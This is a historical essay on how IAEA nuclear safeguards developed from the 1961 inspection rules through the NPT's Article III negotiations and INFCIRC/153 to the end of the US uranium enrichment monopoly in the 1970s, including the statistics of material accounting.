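Small quantities of nuclear material were exempt from safeguards. A country could have up to 10 tonnes of natural uranium in peaceful use without them, so Japan's three tonnes alone would not have required safeguards. The limit for plutonium or fully enriched uranium was 200 grams. Reactors below 3 megawatts were also exempt, up to a total of 6 megawatts per country, although their fuel could still be subject to safeguards. Seven of the nine reactors that the United States had helped developing countries complete by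 1964 were below 3 megawatts.

The number of inspections depended on how much material a reactor held, used or could make in a year. The IAEA counted plutonium at its full weight but multiplied the weight of enriched uranium by the square of its enrichment. The 6 kilograms of uranium-235 in Israel's 1955 agreement came in about 30 kilograms of uranium enriched to 20 per cent, which would count as 30 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 1.2 kilograms. A reactor whose material counted as more than 1 and up to 5 kilograms could have one routine inspection a year, and each further 5 kilograms added another, up to six.

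The IAEA wanted the standard deviation of the measurement error between two inspections to stay below 0.2 kilograms, about a thirtieth of the plutonium in the Nagasaki bomb. If errors follow a bell curve, the actual error would exceed one standard deviation about a third of the time.

A separate document of June 1961 set out how inspectors should behave. A country could reject any inspector and was entitled to at least a week's notice of routine visits. It could also send its own officials with the inspectors and choose where they entered and left the country. Many governments were shocked at the idea of letting foreigners into their most advanced laboratories and worried about industrial and military spying.

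India and the United Arab Republic led the opposition to the 1961 rules, with support from the Soviet bloc and some other developing countries. Afghanistan, Burma, Ceylon, India and Indonesia proposed a voluntary system that each country would run itself. The Soviet Union wanted every country to negotiate its own terms. Both proposals failed. As in 1956, the opponents' best argument was that the nuclear powers would be exempt.

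The supporters of safeguards also disagreed among themselves. Britain suggested the exemption for 10 tonnes of natural uranium. The United States thought it too generous and wanted to limit it to countries that could not produce more than 2 kilograms of fissile material a year. Britain and Canada thought this limit would interfere with their trade, and the final rules did not include the limit.

### Moscow changes its position

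In 1961 Soviet delegates still described safeguards as a spider's web that capitalists had designed to hold back the nuclear progress of developing countries. When the General Conference elected Sigvard Eklund, a Swedish scientist backed by the West, to succeed Cole that year, the Soviet governor, Vassily Emelyanov, walked out. But in June 1963 Emelyanov voted to extend the rules to large reactors, and he told a startled Board that his government had always regarded safeguards as the Agency's most important task.

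The change was less sudden than the speech made it seem. The Board had already agreed to the extension in principle in February, without a dissenting vote. Ozga also finds that the Soviet Union joined India and Czechoslovakia in objecting to the details, and dates the clearest change to the negotiations of the next two years.

Bertrand Goldschmidt, the French governor, attributed the change mainly to better relations between the superpowers after the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. The timing fits his explanation well. He also connected the treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere with this thaw, but the treaty came two months after the Soviet vote, so it was another result of the thaw and not a cause of the vote.

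China probably mattered too. Nikita Khrushchev later wrote that the Soviet Union had given the Chinese almost everything they asked for and had packed a prototype bomb for them before cancelling the shipment at the last moment. Fischer warns that Khrushchev was not always reliable, but Moscow had certainly helped a country that became its enemy. Soviet advisers left China in 1960, but Moscow still opposed the safeguards rules in January 1961, so the Chinese experience does not explain the timing on its own.

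Fischer thinks the underlying cause was Soviet concern about West Germany's growing nuclear programme. In 1966 Poland and Czechoslovakia offered to accept inspection of their whole programmes if West Germany did the same, which supports this explanation. But in 1963 the Euratom agreement still kept the IAEA out of West Germany, and Fischer concedes that nobody could be sure this would change. If he is right, Moscow was building up a system in the hope of using it there later. Ozga says the Soviets were also worried about Japan, where the IAEA was about to start inspecting more plants.

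These causes are compatible, and none of them depended on the American lead in reactors or fuel. Supporting safeguards also placed little burden on the Soviet Union, since it did not offer the IAEA any of its own reactors to inspect. The Western countries had been able to outvote the Soviet Union in the Board since 1958, but rules that both superpowers supported had more authority.

### Larger reactors and other plants

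The General Conference endorsed the extension by 57 votes to 4, with 6 abstentions, and the Board gave final approval on 26 February 1964. The IAEA's *The Agency's Safeguards* (1964) applied to reactors of 100 megawatts or more. It covered every generation of material made in them, which closed a large gap in the 1961 rules. If the formula gave more than twelve inspections a year, inspectors could have access at all times. India did not block the extension despite its earlier criticism. Fischer suggests this was because India was buying power reactors from Canada and the United States, and the IAEA could not inspect those reactors under the old limit.

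Randers then led a full revision of the rules, which became INFCIRC/66. According to Willrich, a writer on international law, the Board provisionally adopted the new text without dissent on 25 February 1965 and put it into effect on 28 September. Fischer gives the February vote as 22 to 0 with 2 abstentions, and the final vote as unanimous. The Board extended the rules to reprocessing plants in 1966 and, in 1968, to plants that convert nuclear material or make fuel.

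| Rules | What they added | Limit on routine inspections | Board's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| INFCIRC/26, 1961 | reactors below 100 megawatts | six a year | approved over Indian and Soviet opposition |
| Extension, 1964 | larger reactors | twelve a year, then access at all times | agreed in principle without dissent in February 1963 |
| INFCIRC/66, 1965 | one set of rules for all reactors | twelve a year, then access at all times | 22 to 0 with 2 abstentions, then unanimous |
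| Addition, 1966 | reprocessing plants | two a year for small plants, access at all times for others | unanimous |
| Addition, 1968 | conversion and fuel fabrication plants | two a year for small plants, access at all times for others | unanimous |

The IAEA's *The Agency's Safeguards System (1965, as Provisionally Extended in 1966 and 1968)* (1968) contains the full rules. Inspectors had access to a reactor at all times if it held more than 60 kilograms of nuclear material, by the IAEA's formula, or used or could make more than that in a year. The American power reactor Yankee was well above this limit. For the other kinds of plant the limit was only 5 kilograms, because material there is often loose or in solution and easier to divert. Neither the 1966 nor the 1968 addition covered enrichment plants, and the rules did not cover heavy water.

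Governments used the revision to protect their industries. The new rules required the IAEA to avoid hampering a country's economic development, to guard commercial secrets and to keep inspections to the minimum needed. Inspectors could review a plant's design only to see whether safeguards would work there. India and Japan wanted to raise the exemption for fissile material from 200 grams to 5 kilograms, nearly enough plutonium for a Nagasaki bomb. The final text set the exemption at 1 kilogram.

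The right of access at all times caused a longer dispute. The United Arab Republic wanted notice of every inspection. India wanted to allow surprise visits only where a country's own agreement provided for them. Japan argued that two announced visits and one surprise visit a year should normally be enough, even for a large reactor. The Board accepted a Dutch compromise that kept the right to arrive without notice but left the procedure to each agreement, so a country could still bargain for some warning.

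The rules were also weak on how long safeguards should last. They called it "desirable" for safeguards to continue on plutonium made under an agreement, but did not require it. American negotiators had asked for this flexibility because they feared a strict rule would discourage countries from accepting IAEA inspection.

Several governments had doubts about the two additions. India and Pakistan questioned the need to inspect fuel fabrication. South Africa feared intensive inspection of the whole industry, and Japan wanted fewer inspections of power reactors in return. But with both superpowers in favour, the votes were unanimous.

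### Handing over American inspections

Since 1956, the United States had planned to transfer its inspections to an international agency, and its bilateral agreements provided for talks about doing so. Japan proposed such a transfer in September 1958. American officials agreed but wanted to wait until the IAEA was ready.

On 23 September 1963 the United States, Japan and the IAEA signed the first three-party agreement. The United States and Japan kept their supply agreement, but the IAEA took over inspection of all American-supplied nuclear plants and fuel in Japan, including two large reactors and 11 smaller reactors and test assemblies. That month Britain and Japan said they would make the same arrangement for British-supplied plants and fuel, including the Tokai power station.

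Fischer writes that every American partner except Japan at first objected strenuously to IAEA inspection. They knew the American inspectors and got on well with them, while an IAEA inspector might come from a hostile country. According to a 1962 American memorandum cited by Ozga, these governments saw the Agency as technically unqualified, inefficient and a possible cover for spies.

Once the United States expected a nearly complete set of rules soon, it decided to insist on IAEA safeguards in every new or amended agreement, except those with Euratom. It succeeded because many of the agreements were due for renewal and its customers still needed American supplies. In 1964, for example, the Israeli government planned to let its American agreement expire and get enriched uranium through the IAEA instead. That December it decided to keep buying directly from the United States, and it accepted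 IAEA inspection of the American material as part of the extension.

In April 1965 Glenn Seaborg, the AEC's chairman, told the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy that 20 countries had accepted IAEA safeguards or agreed to them in principle. Twelve had three-party agreements: Argentina, Austria, Greece, Iran, Japan, Norway, the Philippines, Portugal, South Africa, South Vietnam, Taiwan and Thailand. Finland, Mexico, Yugoslavia, Pakistan and the Congo had accepted safeguards because they received American help through the Agency. Brazil, India and Israel had agreed to safeguards in principle.

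The American lead had a direct effect here. These countries accepted IAEA inspectors in place of American ones because they needed American fuel and equipment. The Soviet change of position made the rules easier to agree on, but it gave them no reason to prefer IAEA inspectors. Washington did not use its leverage as a supplier on Euratom, because it had other political aims there.

### Inspectors in American reactors

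The IAEA also needed somewhere to practise inspections. In 1962 its staff carried out their first, checking the design of NORA, a Norwegian research reactor that produced almost no power. The same year the United States arranged for them to inspect four American civilian reactors of different types. According to the IAEA, the reactors the United States had offered included a power plant under construction at Piqua, Ohio.

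In August 1964 the United States added the Yankee plant to the facilities it had opened to IAEA inspection. Inspectors visited three times over the next eight months, twice without warning the government or the plant's managers. Seaborg told Congress that surprise visits were an important technique for large plants. Opening Yankee also let Washington show other governments that it thought the inspections reasonable.

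The American offer to accept inspections had limits. Under the 1962 agreement, the inspectors did not get the full legal protections that IAEA officials normally had, and the United States could withhold classified information. In 1964 it promised to keep fixed amounts of nuclear material under inspection but did not accept permanent safeguards on any particular material. The offer did not restrict American weapons plants. It gave the inspectors useful training but did little to answer the complaint that the nuclear powers were exempt from safeguards.

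The most demanding exercise was in August and September 1967 at a reprocessing plant in West Valley, New York. Ten inspectors stayed while the plant processed ten tons of used fuel from Yankee, and they tried to account for all the nuclear material. The amount unaccounted for was less than 0.3 per cent, a much smaller gap than at the 1940s plant that Ozga describes. But in a plant that separated a tonne of plutonium a year, a gap of 0.3 per cent would be 3 kilograms, half the plutonium in the Nagasaki bomb.

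The Agency's workload grew quickly. In June 1964 it had safeguards agreements with 11 countries, covering 36 reactors. By June 1970 the Board had approved agreements with 32 countries, covering 68 research reactors, ten power reactors, two pilot reprocessing plants and two other fuel plants. The safeguards budget rose from $354,000 in 1965 to $1.27 million in 1970.

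## How did inspection of single shipments become inspection of whole countries?

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in July 1968, requires every member without nuclear weapons to put all the nuclear material in its peaceful activities under IAEA safeguards, whoever supplied it. American and Soviet negotiators worked out this rule together. West Germany, Italy and Japan were slow to accept it, and in 1970–71 the IAEA's members limited where inspectors could routinely go and how long they could spend there.

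### The gap in the older rules

Early safeguards covered only the plants, fuel and equipment named in an agreement. A country could have an American reactor under inspection and another reactor that was not inspected at all. After France tested a bomb in 1960 and China in 1964, more governments wanted inspection of all of a country's nuclear activities. Fischer calls the older safeguards "clearly inadequate" to deter the spread of weapons. Latin American governments acted first, signing the Treaty of Tlatelolco in February 1967. The treaty bans nuclear weapons in the region and requires IAEA safeguards on its members' nuclear activities.

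Under a worldwide treaty, countries with nuclear weapons would promise not to hand them over, and the others would promise not to make or acquire them. George Bunn was the chief lawyer of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA), which handled the talks. In *Brief History of NPT Safeguards Article* (2006), he recalls that negotiators thought transfers very difficult to verify. Before China's first test, for example, inspectors could hardly have shown that the Soviet Union had not given China bomb designs or plutonium. They could check whether a country was making a bomb from its civilian material, but this meant inspecting only the countries without weapons.

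The first American draft, of August 1965, required members only to "cooperate in facilitating" the use of IAEA "or equivalent international safeguards". The word "equivalent" left room for Euratom, which inspected itself. The head of the American delegation admitted that the article did not set out precise obligations.

Washington and Moscow first had to settle a dispute about NATO. The Soviet Union wanted to ensure that West Germany never got control of nuclear weapons through a jointly owned Western force. According to the Soviet diplomat Timerbaev (1999), in *Russia And Nuclear Nonproliferation, 1945-1968*, ACDA's director, William Foster, advised in August 1966 that no treaty was possible unless it also banned transfers through groups of countries. The United States gave up the idea of a jointly owned force but kept its existing arrangements with NATO allies. On 24 August 1967, the two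 governments presented identical draft treaties to the disarmament conference in Geneva, with Article III, on safeguards, left blank.

### The bookkeeper and the auditor

The Soviet Union wanted IAEA inspectors in every Euratom country except France, which it accepted as a nuclear power. It dismissed Euratom's own system as self-inspection. But the IAEA could not simply replace Euratom. Foster explained why to his Soviet counterpart, Alexei Roshchin, in August 1967, according to an internal ACDA history that the U.S. Department of State (2018) declassified. Euratom legally owned all the fissile material in peaceful use in its member countries. At four of its plants, national officials could not carry out an inspection without Euratom's consent.

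Adrian Fisher, Foster's deputy, suggested treating Euratom's inspectors like a company's bookkeepers and the IAEA's like outside auditors. Euratom would keep inspecting, and the IAEA would check its work often enough to trust the result. Some Euratom experts were interested and others were opposed.

Bunn and a colleague then worked out a text with two Soviet delegates, although neither side had permission to change its government's position. Bunn drew on the Tlatelolco treaty, IAEA documents, earlier American drafts and Fisher's idea. Timerbaev supplied the most useful phrase, which let countries make agreements with the IAEA "either individually or together with other states". Euratom could therefore negotiate for its members without the treaty naming it. To protect themselves, each side told its own government that the text was the other side's draft.

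Foster's *Telegram From the Mission in Geneva to the Department of State* (1967) describes the text of 1 September as a Soviet compromise, as does the ACDA history, but Bunn says Foster privately told Secretary of State Dean Rusk what had really happened. Bunn had reason to remember his own part favorably, but the cable also reports informal meetings between the same four delegates in the days before, which is consistent with his account.

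The September text required safeguards on "all source or special fissionable material in all peaceful nuclear activities" of a member without nuclear weapons. This wording extended inspection from particular items to a country's whole civilian programme, and the final treaty kept it. Most of the later argument was about who would inspect and what they could see.

### What West Germany, Italy and Japan feared

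The allies had several complaints about the September text, many of them involving commercial worries. The text extended safeguards to plants as well as material. Japan's ambassador in Geneva told Fisher that Japanese industry disliked the existing IAEA rules and feared that the treaty would make them permanent and let the Soviets demand inspection of every plant. West Germany and Italy did not want IAEA inspectors, some of whom might be Soviet citizens, in their most advanced plants.

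They also worried about France, which would not sign the treaty. If IAEA inspection undermined Euratom, France might escape Euratom's controls as well. Roberto Gaja of the Italian foreign ministry thought France would then attract nuclear investment from its inspected neighbours. John Leddy, the American assistant secretary of state for European affairs, doubted that investment would move for this reason. Gaja's fear was speculative, but French firms would still compete with German and Italian ones without facing the same inspectors.

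The allies also feared what they called the "guillotine". The text gave countries two years after the treaty took effect to bring an agreement with the IAEA into force. If Euratom and the IAEA had not agreed by then, Italy and West Germany expected the IAEA to impose its own system. A British analysis found no guillotine clause in the Soviet text but thought an earlier American draft contained one.

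The West German government was divided over the treaty itself. In October 1967 its science minister, Gerhard Stoltenberg, and a senior defence official, Karl Carstens, reportedly advised Chancellor Kurt Georg Kiesinger to block it. Foreign Minister Willy Brandt persuaded him to take a milder position. Brandt wrote to Rusk that his government had already stopped insisting that safeguards apply to everyone, but would not accept "double controls" by Euratom and the IAEA.

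The Americans disagreed about how hard to press. Foster and Fisher wanted a complete treaty before the UN General Assembly took it up. Leddy and George McGhee, the ambassador in Bonn, wanted to give the allies time, and McGhee described West Germany as "perhaps our most crucial ally". Washington waited until the end of October, when the five Euratom countries other than France had agreed on common principles. The five wanted safeguards to apply to material, not plants, and wanted the IAEA to verify Euratom's system under an agreement between the two. Until that agreement was concluded, they wanted existing supply commitments to Euratom to stand, and they wanted no deadline that would weaken its position in the talks.

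### Arguing over a comma

On 2 November Fisher gave Roshchin a revised text. Countries would now accept "safeguards, as set forth in an agreement" with the IAEA, in accordance with the Agency's Statute and its safeguards system. The revision dropped the sentence extending the procedures to plants, but inspectors could still enter a plant to check the material in it. Roshchin objected mainly that the text no longer said "IAEA safeguards". He said the Soviet Union had persuaded its allies to accept inspection on the understanding that a single system would apply to everyone.

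A week later he proposed a version that moved the reference to the IAEA's system so that it described the safeguards rather than the agreement. Foster wanted to accept the change, but Leddy thought it would bind Euratom to the IAEA's own methods. The British thought the two versions differed mainly in presentation and that a comma might reconcile them. Rusk sided with Leddy and appealed to the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, to accept the November text. Gromyko replied that his government did not like verification "en famille" and that the Euratom countries were trying to blackmail it.

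Fisher concluded from a German memorandum of 21 November that Bonn wanted "verification" to mean no IAEA inspectors in Euratom countries. He advised Rusk that the United States could not defend this position because it would place Western Europe outside any future nuclear inspection agreement. The Soviets suspected that the Americans would settle for a check of Euratom's paperwork. Both governments therefore had reason to fear a vague text, although the Americans assured the Soviets that they did not intend a paper check.

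Some American officials were ready to give up on requiring safeguards. In December, Farley argued that Article III gave only "marginal additional assurance", because it covered declared plants and would not stop a determined government from building a secret one. Henry Owen, the State Department's head of policy planning, suggested that if there was no agreement by 15 January, the article should only encourage safeguards. ACDA answered that inspection would calm suspicions between rivals such as Egypt and Israel, and that Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy strongly supported it. Farley was right about secret plants, as Iraq later showed, but that did not make inspecting declared material useless.

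### President Johnson's offer

On 2 December 1967 President Lyndon Johnson announced that the United States would let the IAEA inspect all its nuclear activities except those with "direct national security significance". The inspections would begin when safeguards under the treaty did. Britain made a similar offer.

The offer addressed the complaint about commercial disadvantage more directly than any change to the text could. Inspectors who might learn trade secrets or slow down work at a West German fuel plant might now do the same at an American one. Canada had already said it would reconsider its objections to unequal treatment if the two governments made such a promise. Kiesinger welcomed the announcement in a cordial letter, which the Americans treated as replacing the German memorandum that had alarmed Fisher.

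The American offer was voluntary, however, and did not make the treaty's obligations equal. American weapons plants stayed closed to inspectors, and the Soviet Union refused to open any of its plants. The IAEA also had no need to inspect every American reactor, since the United States was already known to have nuclear weapons. The agreement that carried out the offer did not take effect until 1980. The IAEA has inspected only a small number of the plants on the American list, so most American companies never bore the same burden as their competitors abroad.

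### The January settlement

When the Geneva talks resumed in January 1968, Roshchin asked whether the November text was the best the Americans could offer. Fisher had once remarked that safeguards under an agreement with the IAEA could not conceivably be anything but IAEA safeguards. Roshchin said his government would accept the text if the Americans formally repeated Fisher's remark.

Washington still avoided the phrase "IAEA safeguards". It offered a statement that any agreement must enable the IAEA to provide "assurance that no diversion is taking place". Moscow agreed on the morning of 18 January, and the two delegations presented the completed draft that afternoon. Fisher then read out three principles for carrying out the article:

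- all members must be able to have confidence in the safeguards;
- a group of countries could meet its obligations through another international organisation;
- the IAEA should make use of existing records and safeguards, provided it could satisfy itself that nobody was diverting material to weapons.

The settlement gave the Euratom countries the wording they wanted and gave the Soviet Union an interpretation of it. The most difficult question, how many inspections the IAEA would carry out itself, was left for later talks between the IAEA and Euratom.

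The Euratom countries also had a strong position in those talks because, as Fisher had pointed out in October, they could sign the treaty and refuse to ratify it until they had a satisfactory agreement. They did so. West Germany did not sign until November 1969, though Bunn recalls that all five signed on the first day. All five ratified in 1975, two years after signing an agreement with the IAEA that let its inspectors do part of their work by observing Euratom's inspectors. Japan insisted on comparable treatment and ratified in 1976.

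### The committee of 1970–71

The treaty came into force on 5 March 1970, and its members had 180 days to start negotiating with the IAEA. The old rules gave inspectors access at all times to large reactors and to most plants handling substantial amounts of plutonium. Industrial countries did not want to accept such access across their entire civilian industry. In April the Board of Governors set up a committee, open to all IAEA members, to write a model agreement. The committee worked from June 1970 to March 1971, and the Board approved the agreement in April 1971. It is usually called by its document number, INFCIRC/153.

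Under the agreement, a country first reports all the nuclear material it has, and inspectors check the list. The country must also run its own accounting system, which the IAEA tests with independent measurements. In effect, the committee applied Fisher's idea of bookkeepers and auditors to every country.

The country and the IAEA divide each plant into material balance areas, where they can measure everything that enters and leaves. At intervals the operator stops or clears the process and measures what is there. The calculation is simple:

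material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

For example, an area starts the year with 500 kilograms of plutonium, receives 8,000 and ships 7,960, so it should have 540 kilograms left. If the operator finds 470, then 70 kilograms are unaccounted for. The plutonium may be stuck in pipes, somebody may have taken it, or the instruments may be wrong.

On routine inspections, inspectors can go only to "strategic points", where they can get the information needed to check the accounts. This idea owed much to engineers at the West German nuclear centre in Karlsruhe, who wanted instruments to follow the flow of material so that inspectors would need to see less of the plant. The treaty's preamble had endorsed the approach, and the Americans had added a reference to the preamble in Article III at German suggestion.

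The agreement also limits how many days inspectors can spend at a plant. For a reactor the limit is normally 50 inspector-days a year. For plants that process plutonium or uranium enriched above 5 per cent, the formula is 30 × √E, where E is roughly the number of kilograms of plutonium, or its equivalent in uranium, that the plant holds or handles in a year. The formula gives 300 inspector-days for a plant handling 100 kilograms, but the limit for these plants can't be set below 450. At 8,000 kilograms the limit is about 2,680, enough for seven inspectors every day of the year. Because of the square root, doubling the amount of material raises the formula's result by only about 41 per cent.

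| Provision | What it protected | What the IAEA gave up |
|---|---|---|
| A country's own accounting system | the role of Euratom and national authorities | sole charge of the accounts |
| A special balance area around a secret process | manufacturing methods | a routine view of that step |
| Strategic points | trade secrets and normal work at the plant | routine access to the whole plant |
| Caps on inspection days | operators' time and costs | freedom to add routine visits without limit |
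| A start after mining and ore processing | the mining industry | full accounts of uranium from the ground up |

In return for these concessions, the IAEA gained the right to follow all declared peaceful material in a country, usually from a few agreed points. It could ask for a special inspection beyond those points if it thought its information was inadequate, but the inspection required the country's agreement or a decision by the Board that the matter was urgent. The Statute gave inspectors wider access than this, but only where a country had asked for help or inspection.

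The agreement also gave inspectors a more manageable aim, the "timely detection" of a significant quantity of nuclear material diverted to weapons or "for purposes unknown". They do not have to prove what a government intends, a task that had helped persuade the American consultants of 1946 to reject inspection. Under INFCIRC/153, unexplained missing material is enough to raise the alarm, and the Board can act if the IAEA cannot verify that no material has gone to weapons.

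### When 1 per cent is ten bombs

The committee did not say how much material was significant or how soon inspectors had to detect its diversion. The IAEA later set the significant quantity of plutonium at 8 kilograms because it could not rule out that a country could make a bomb from that amount, even after losing some in manufacture. It aims to detect the diversion of separated plutonium within about a month, since a prepared country could turn the material into bomb parts in weeks or less.

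Japan's reprocessing plant at Rokkasho is designed to separate about 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year. At a plant that size, a measurement error of 1 per cent would leave an uncertainty of 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities. The 70 kilograms missing in the example above would fall within that uncertainty, so the accounts alone could not show whether there had been a theft.

The problem is worse if inspectors want to be confident. Suppose the 80 kilograms are one standard deviation and the errors follow a bell curve. To keep the chance of a false alarm at 5 per cent, the IAEA would have to ignore any gap below about 132 kilograms. It would then have a 95 per cent chance of noticing a diversion only if about twice that amount were taken, 263 kilograms, or 33 significant quantities. Noticing 8 kilograms with the same confidence would require a standard deviation of only 2.4 kilograms,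 or 0.03 per cent of the annual flow. At the West Valley plant in 1967, the gap had been just under 0.3 per cent.

More frequent accounts help detect sudden losses, but they help less with slow theft. If the plant balances its books every month, each balance covers about 667 kilograms and the error falls to 6.7 kilograms. The IAEA could then reliably notice a sudden loss of about 22 kilograms within weeks. But a thief who took 0.7 kilograms a month would still have enough for a bomb after a year. If the monthly errors are independent, they partly cancel out and come to about 23 kilograms over the year. If they all come from one badly calibrated instrument, they add up to 80 kilograms again.

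A plant of this size therefore needs safeguards that do not depend on material accounting. Inspectors have to check the design during construction, before radiation makes the pipes inaccessible. They can then use cameras, seals and radiation detectors to monitor the routes by which plutonium could leave. Sensors can track the level and density of the liquid in the tanks almost continuously, and inspectors can stay on site and analyse samples in their own laboratory. INFCIRC/153 treats accounting as fundamental and calls containment and surveillance "important complementary measures", but at a large reprocessing plant inspectors have to rely heavily on them.

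These measures have limits too. A camera can fail, and a detector at a doorway will miss material removed through a pipe that inspectors do not know about.

### How American was the result?

American negotiators worked hardest on Article III. Its first paragraph is largely the text that Fisher presented in November 1967, which he had assembled from many sources. The opening reflected a British amendment, the second sentence came from a German draft, and the phrase that preserved Euratom's role was Soviet. The time limits came from the Latin American treaty. INFCIRC/153 moved further from American practice, which had been to demand access to all relevant places in U.S. agreements for power reactors.

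The American lead in enriched uranium still mattered. Article III forbids members to supply nuclear material, or equipment specially designed to process it, to a country without nuclear weapons unless the material is under safeguards. In 1967 the Euratom countries had no other large Western source of enriched uranium, so they might eventually have lost their fuel supply if they had permanently refused to deal with the IAEA. Belgium therefore asked for a written assurance that supplies would continue if talks with the IAEA failed. Washington said it expected no conflict but did not give the assurance.

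The ACDA history nevertheless records no American threat to cut off Western Europe's fuel. In October 1967 Washington authorised its ambassador to the European Communities to say, if asked, that it would keep meeting its supply obligations through Euratom. The United States had let Euratom inspect itself in 1958, when the American hold on fuel was at least as strong, so something other than fuel had changed by 1967.

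West Germany wanted assurance that the treaty would not interfere with NATO's nuclear planning, and Rusk promised that there would be no treaty if Moscow rejected the American interpretation on this point. In February 1968 a German official, Georg Duckwitz, asked for a "solemn declaration" that American nuclear and conventional forces would stay ready to defend Europe. The State Department offered only to reaffirm its NATO commitments, adding that a fundamental change in them would justify leaving the treaty. The Germans were not satisfied, but the exchange shows that they were giving up the option of a bomb partly in return for American protection.

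Countries outside the alliances got much less. Washington and Moscow offered a Security Council resolution promising immediate action if a nuclear power attacked a treaty member. American officials privately noted that it created "no new security commitments". An Indian diplomat said that recent events in Vietnam and the Middle East had shown that such assurances were meaningless.

Bell and colleagues (2023) list pressure on allies, leverage over civilian programmes and cooperation with Moscow among the tools of American policy against the spread of nuclear weapons. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2015), give cooperation with Moscow the central role. They compare the superpowers to members of a cartel, who agree to limit competition and punish those who break the agreement. They argue that each superpower had learned from early experience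 that an ally with its own bomb was harder to manage. Widespread restraint was possible only if both superpowers coerced the holdouts, and they could do so only if most countries complied willingly in return for a share of the benefits. They support the theory with the history of the negotiations and data on how the superpowers reacted when countries failed to join or comply.

Much of the record fits this view. Neither superpower would reopen the treaty's first three articles once they had agreed on them, and both opposed Brazil's demand for a right to "peaceful" nuclear explosions. They worked together to stop a conference of non-nuclear countries from meeting before the General Assembly could consider the treaty. China, which stayed outside the treaty, called the draft American-Soviet collusion.

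The theory is less convincing on how the Euratom dispute ended. Gromyko wanted the two superpowers to settle the matter themselves and then bring the American allies into line. Rusk refused, held to the text the allies preferred, and got it. The American embassy in Moscow thought the Soviets had given way because delay would strengthen demands to weaken the treaty. Washington agreed, and believed that the Soviets' original wish to control West Germany had grown into a wider concern about wars in which a third country had nuclear weapons. These were American guesses about Soviet motives, but they fit Moscow's acceptance of a compromise that left Euratom in place.

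Soviet pressure probably best explains why whole-country inspection reached Western Europe at all. The Soviet Union would not present other agreed changes to the treaty until Article III was settled, while several American officials were prepared to drop or weaken the article to spare the allies. ACDA and Congress also resisted these concessions, but they had less leverage than the Soviet government, whose signature the treaty needed. The American contribution was to find terms that both West Germany and the Soviet Union could accept, helped by West Germany's trust in the United States to defend it.

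Joint action did not persuade every country to join the treaty. Canada, India's main nuclear supplier, warned India that staying out might harm relations, and Vikram Sarabhai, the head of India's atomic energy commission, reacted angrily. Washington tried what it called a "hard-sell effort" in early 1968 and was encouraged when the Soviet Union approached India independently. ACDA then advised against further pressure. In April an Indian cabinet committee decided not to sign the treaty as it stood, and inspectors in India continued to inspect only what its individual supply agreements covered.

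## What happened to the rules when other countries could supply the same technology?

In 1970 a Western country that wanted large amounts of enriched uranium had to buy it from the United States. By 1981 it could also buy from European companies or the Soviet Union. The rules for nuclear trade became stricter during this period because an Indian nuclear test in 1974 persuaded the main suppliers to agree on common conditions. The United States had less success when it acted alone. Congress demanded tougher terms from existing partners in 1978, but the countries of Euratom resisted until 1995.

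### How the fuel monopoly ended

Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands formed a joint enrichment group, Urenco, in March 1970. It used gas centrifuges, which spin uranium gas so fast that the heavier isotope collects near the wall. Two years later France organised a second group, Eurodif, to build a diffusion plant. The Soviet Union offered its surplus enrichment capacity to Western Europe. President Nixon decided in 1974 to stay neutral about these sales, according to Kissinger's *National Security Decision Memorandum 250*.

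Customers buy enrichment in separative work units, which measure the effort of separating the isotopes. A 1,000-megawatt reactor needs about 100,000 units a year. Levin and Blumkin (1977), in *Enrichment Supply and Technology Outside the United States*, added up the contracts that the three suppliers had signed with outside buyers by the end of 1976:

| Supplier | Members | Units sold to outsiders | Largest outside buyers | Delivery |
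|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urenco | Britain, West Germany, Netherlands | 3.4 million | Brazil, Switzerland | 1981–94 |
| Eurodif | France, Italy, Belgium, Spain, Iran | 11.5 million | Japan | 1981–90 |
| Soviet Union | – | 23.5 million | West Germany, Spain, Italy, France | 1976–90 |

The Soviet contracts alone would supply about 16 large reactors for 15 years.

The American plants ran out of spare capacity just as these competitors appeared. In May 1973 the AEC began requiring customers to sign contracts eight years before the first delivery, so that it could plan production. Until then, about one year's notice had been enough. European utilities showed little interest at first. Then the oil crisis led several governments to speed up their nuclear programmes, and 33 requests arrived from Western Europe by the 30 June 1974 deadline. According to the GAO, the three American plants could fuel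 at most 320,000 megawatts of reactors, while signed and requested contracts covered 364,000.

The AEC stopped signing long-term contracts on 9 June. It made exceptions for Egypt, Israel and Iran because Nixon had promised them fuel. For everyone else, its first-come, first-served policy would have given Japan 25 of the 27 contracts it wanted and Western Europe one of 33. In August the AEC took six contracts from Japan's share and gave five to France, West Germany and Spain, and one to Puerto Rico. It signed with all 15 waiting American customers and offered firm contracts for 33 of the 78 foreign requests. The other 45 got conditional contracts, which would take effect only if American regulators approved recycled plutonium as reactor fuel. Nixon promised that the United States would supply them regardless of that decision.

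The AEC then stopped taking new enrichment orders. It expected private companies to build the next American enrichment plants, but none had made a firm commitment. The State Department's secret *Report Prepared by an Ad Hoc Interagency Study Group*, of December 1974, warned that the "contracting gap" was pushing customers to look elsewhere or build their own plants. Its first foreign policy goal for any new plan was to restore confidence in the United States as a reliable supplier.

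The same study explained how fuel sales had supported safeguards. Buying American fuel required an agreement for cooperation, which let Washington set conditions even for reactors that other countries had built. A customer that needed refuelling every year or so also had a reason to keep its promises. The GAO warned that the United States might lose this leverage as customers found other suppliers.

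The 1974 halt in new enrichment orders hastened the end of the American monopoly but did not cause it. Urenco and Eurodif both existed before the halt, and the AEC's Brussels office had reported in March 1974 that Europeans did not want the agency's long-term contracts. Montange (1986) wrote in *The Federal Uranium Enrichment Program and the Criteria and Full Cost Recovery* that the halt forced foreign governments to develop competing plants. Montange, a lawyer who had advised clients in the uranium industry, had some reason to blame the government.

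Price does not explain the move to Europe either, since European enrichment was more expensive. In early 1975 the AEC charged $42.10 a unit under its long-term contracts, while Urenco was asking about $100. At those prices, a year's enrichment for a large reactor would have cost about $4 million from the United States and $10 million from Urenco. The comparison is rough, because American charges were due to rise and Urenco was selling deliveries several years ahead, but European governments were evidently willing to pay a good deal for plants they controlled.

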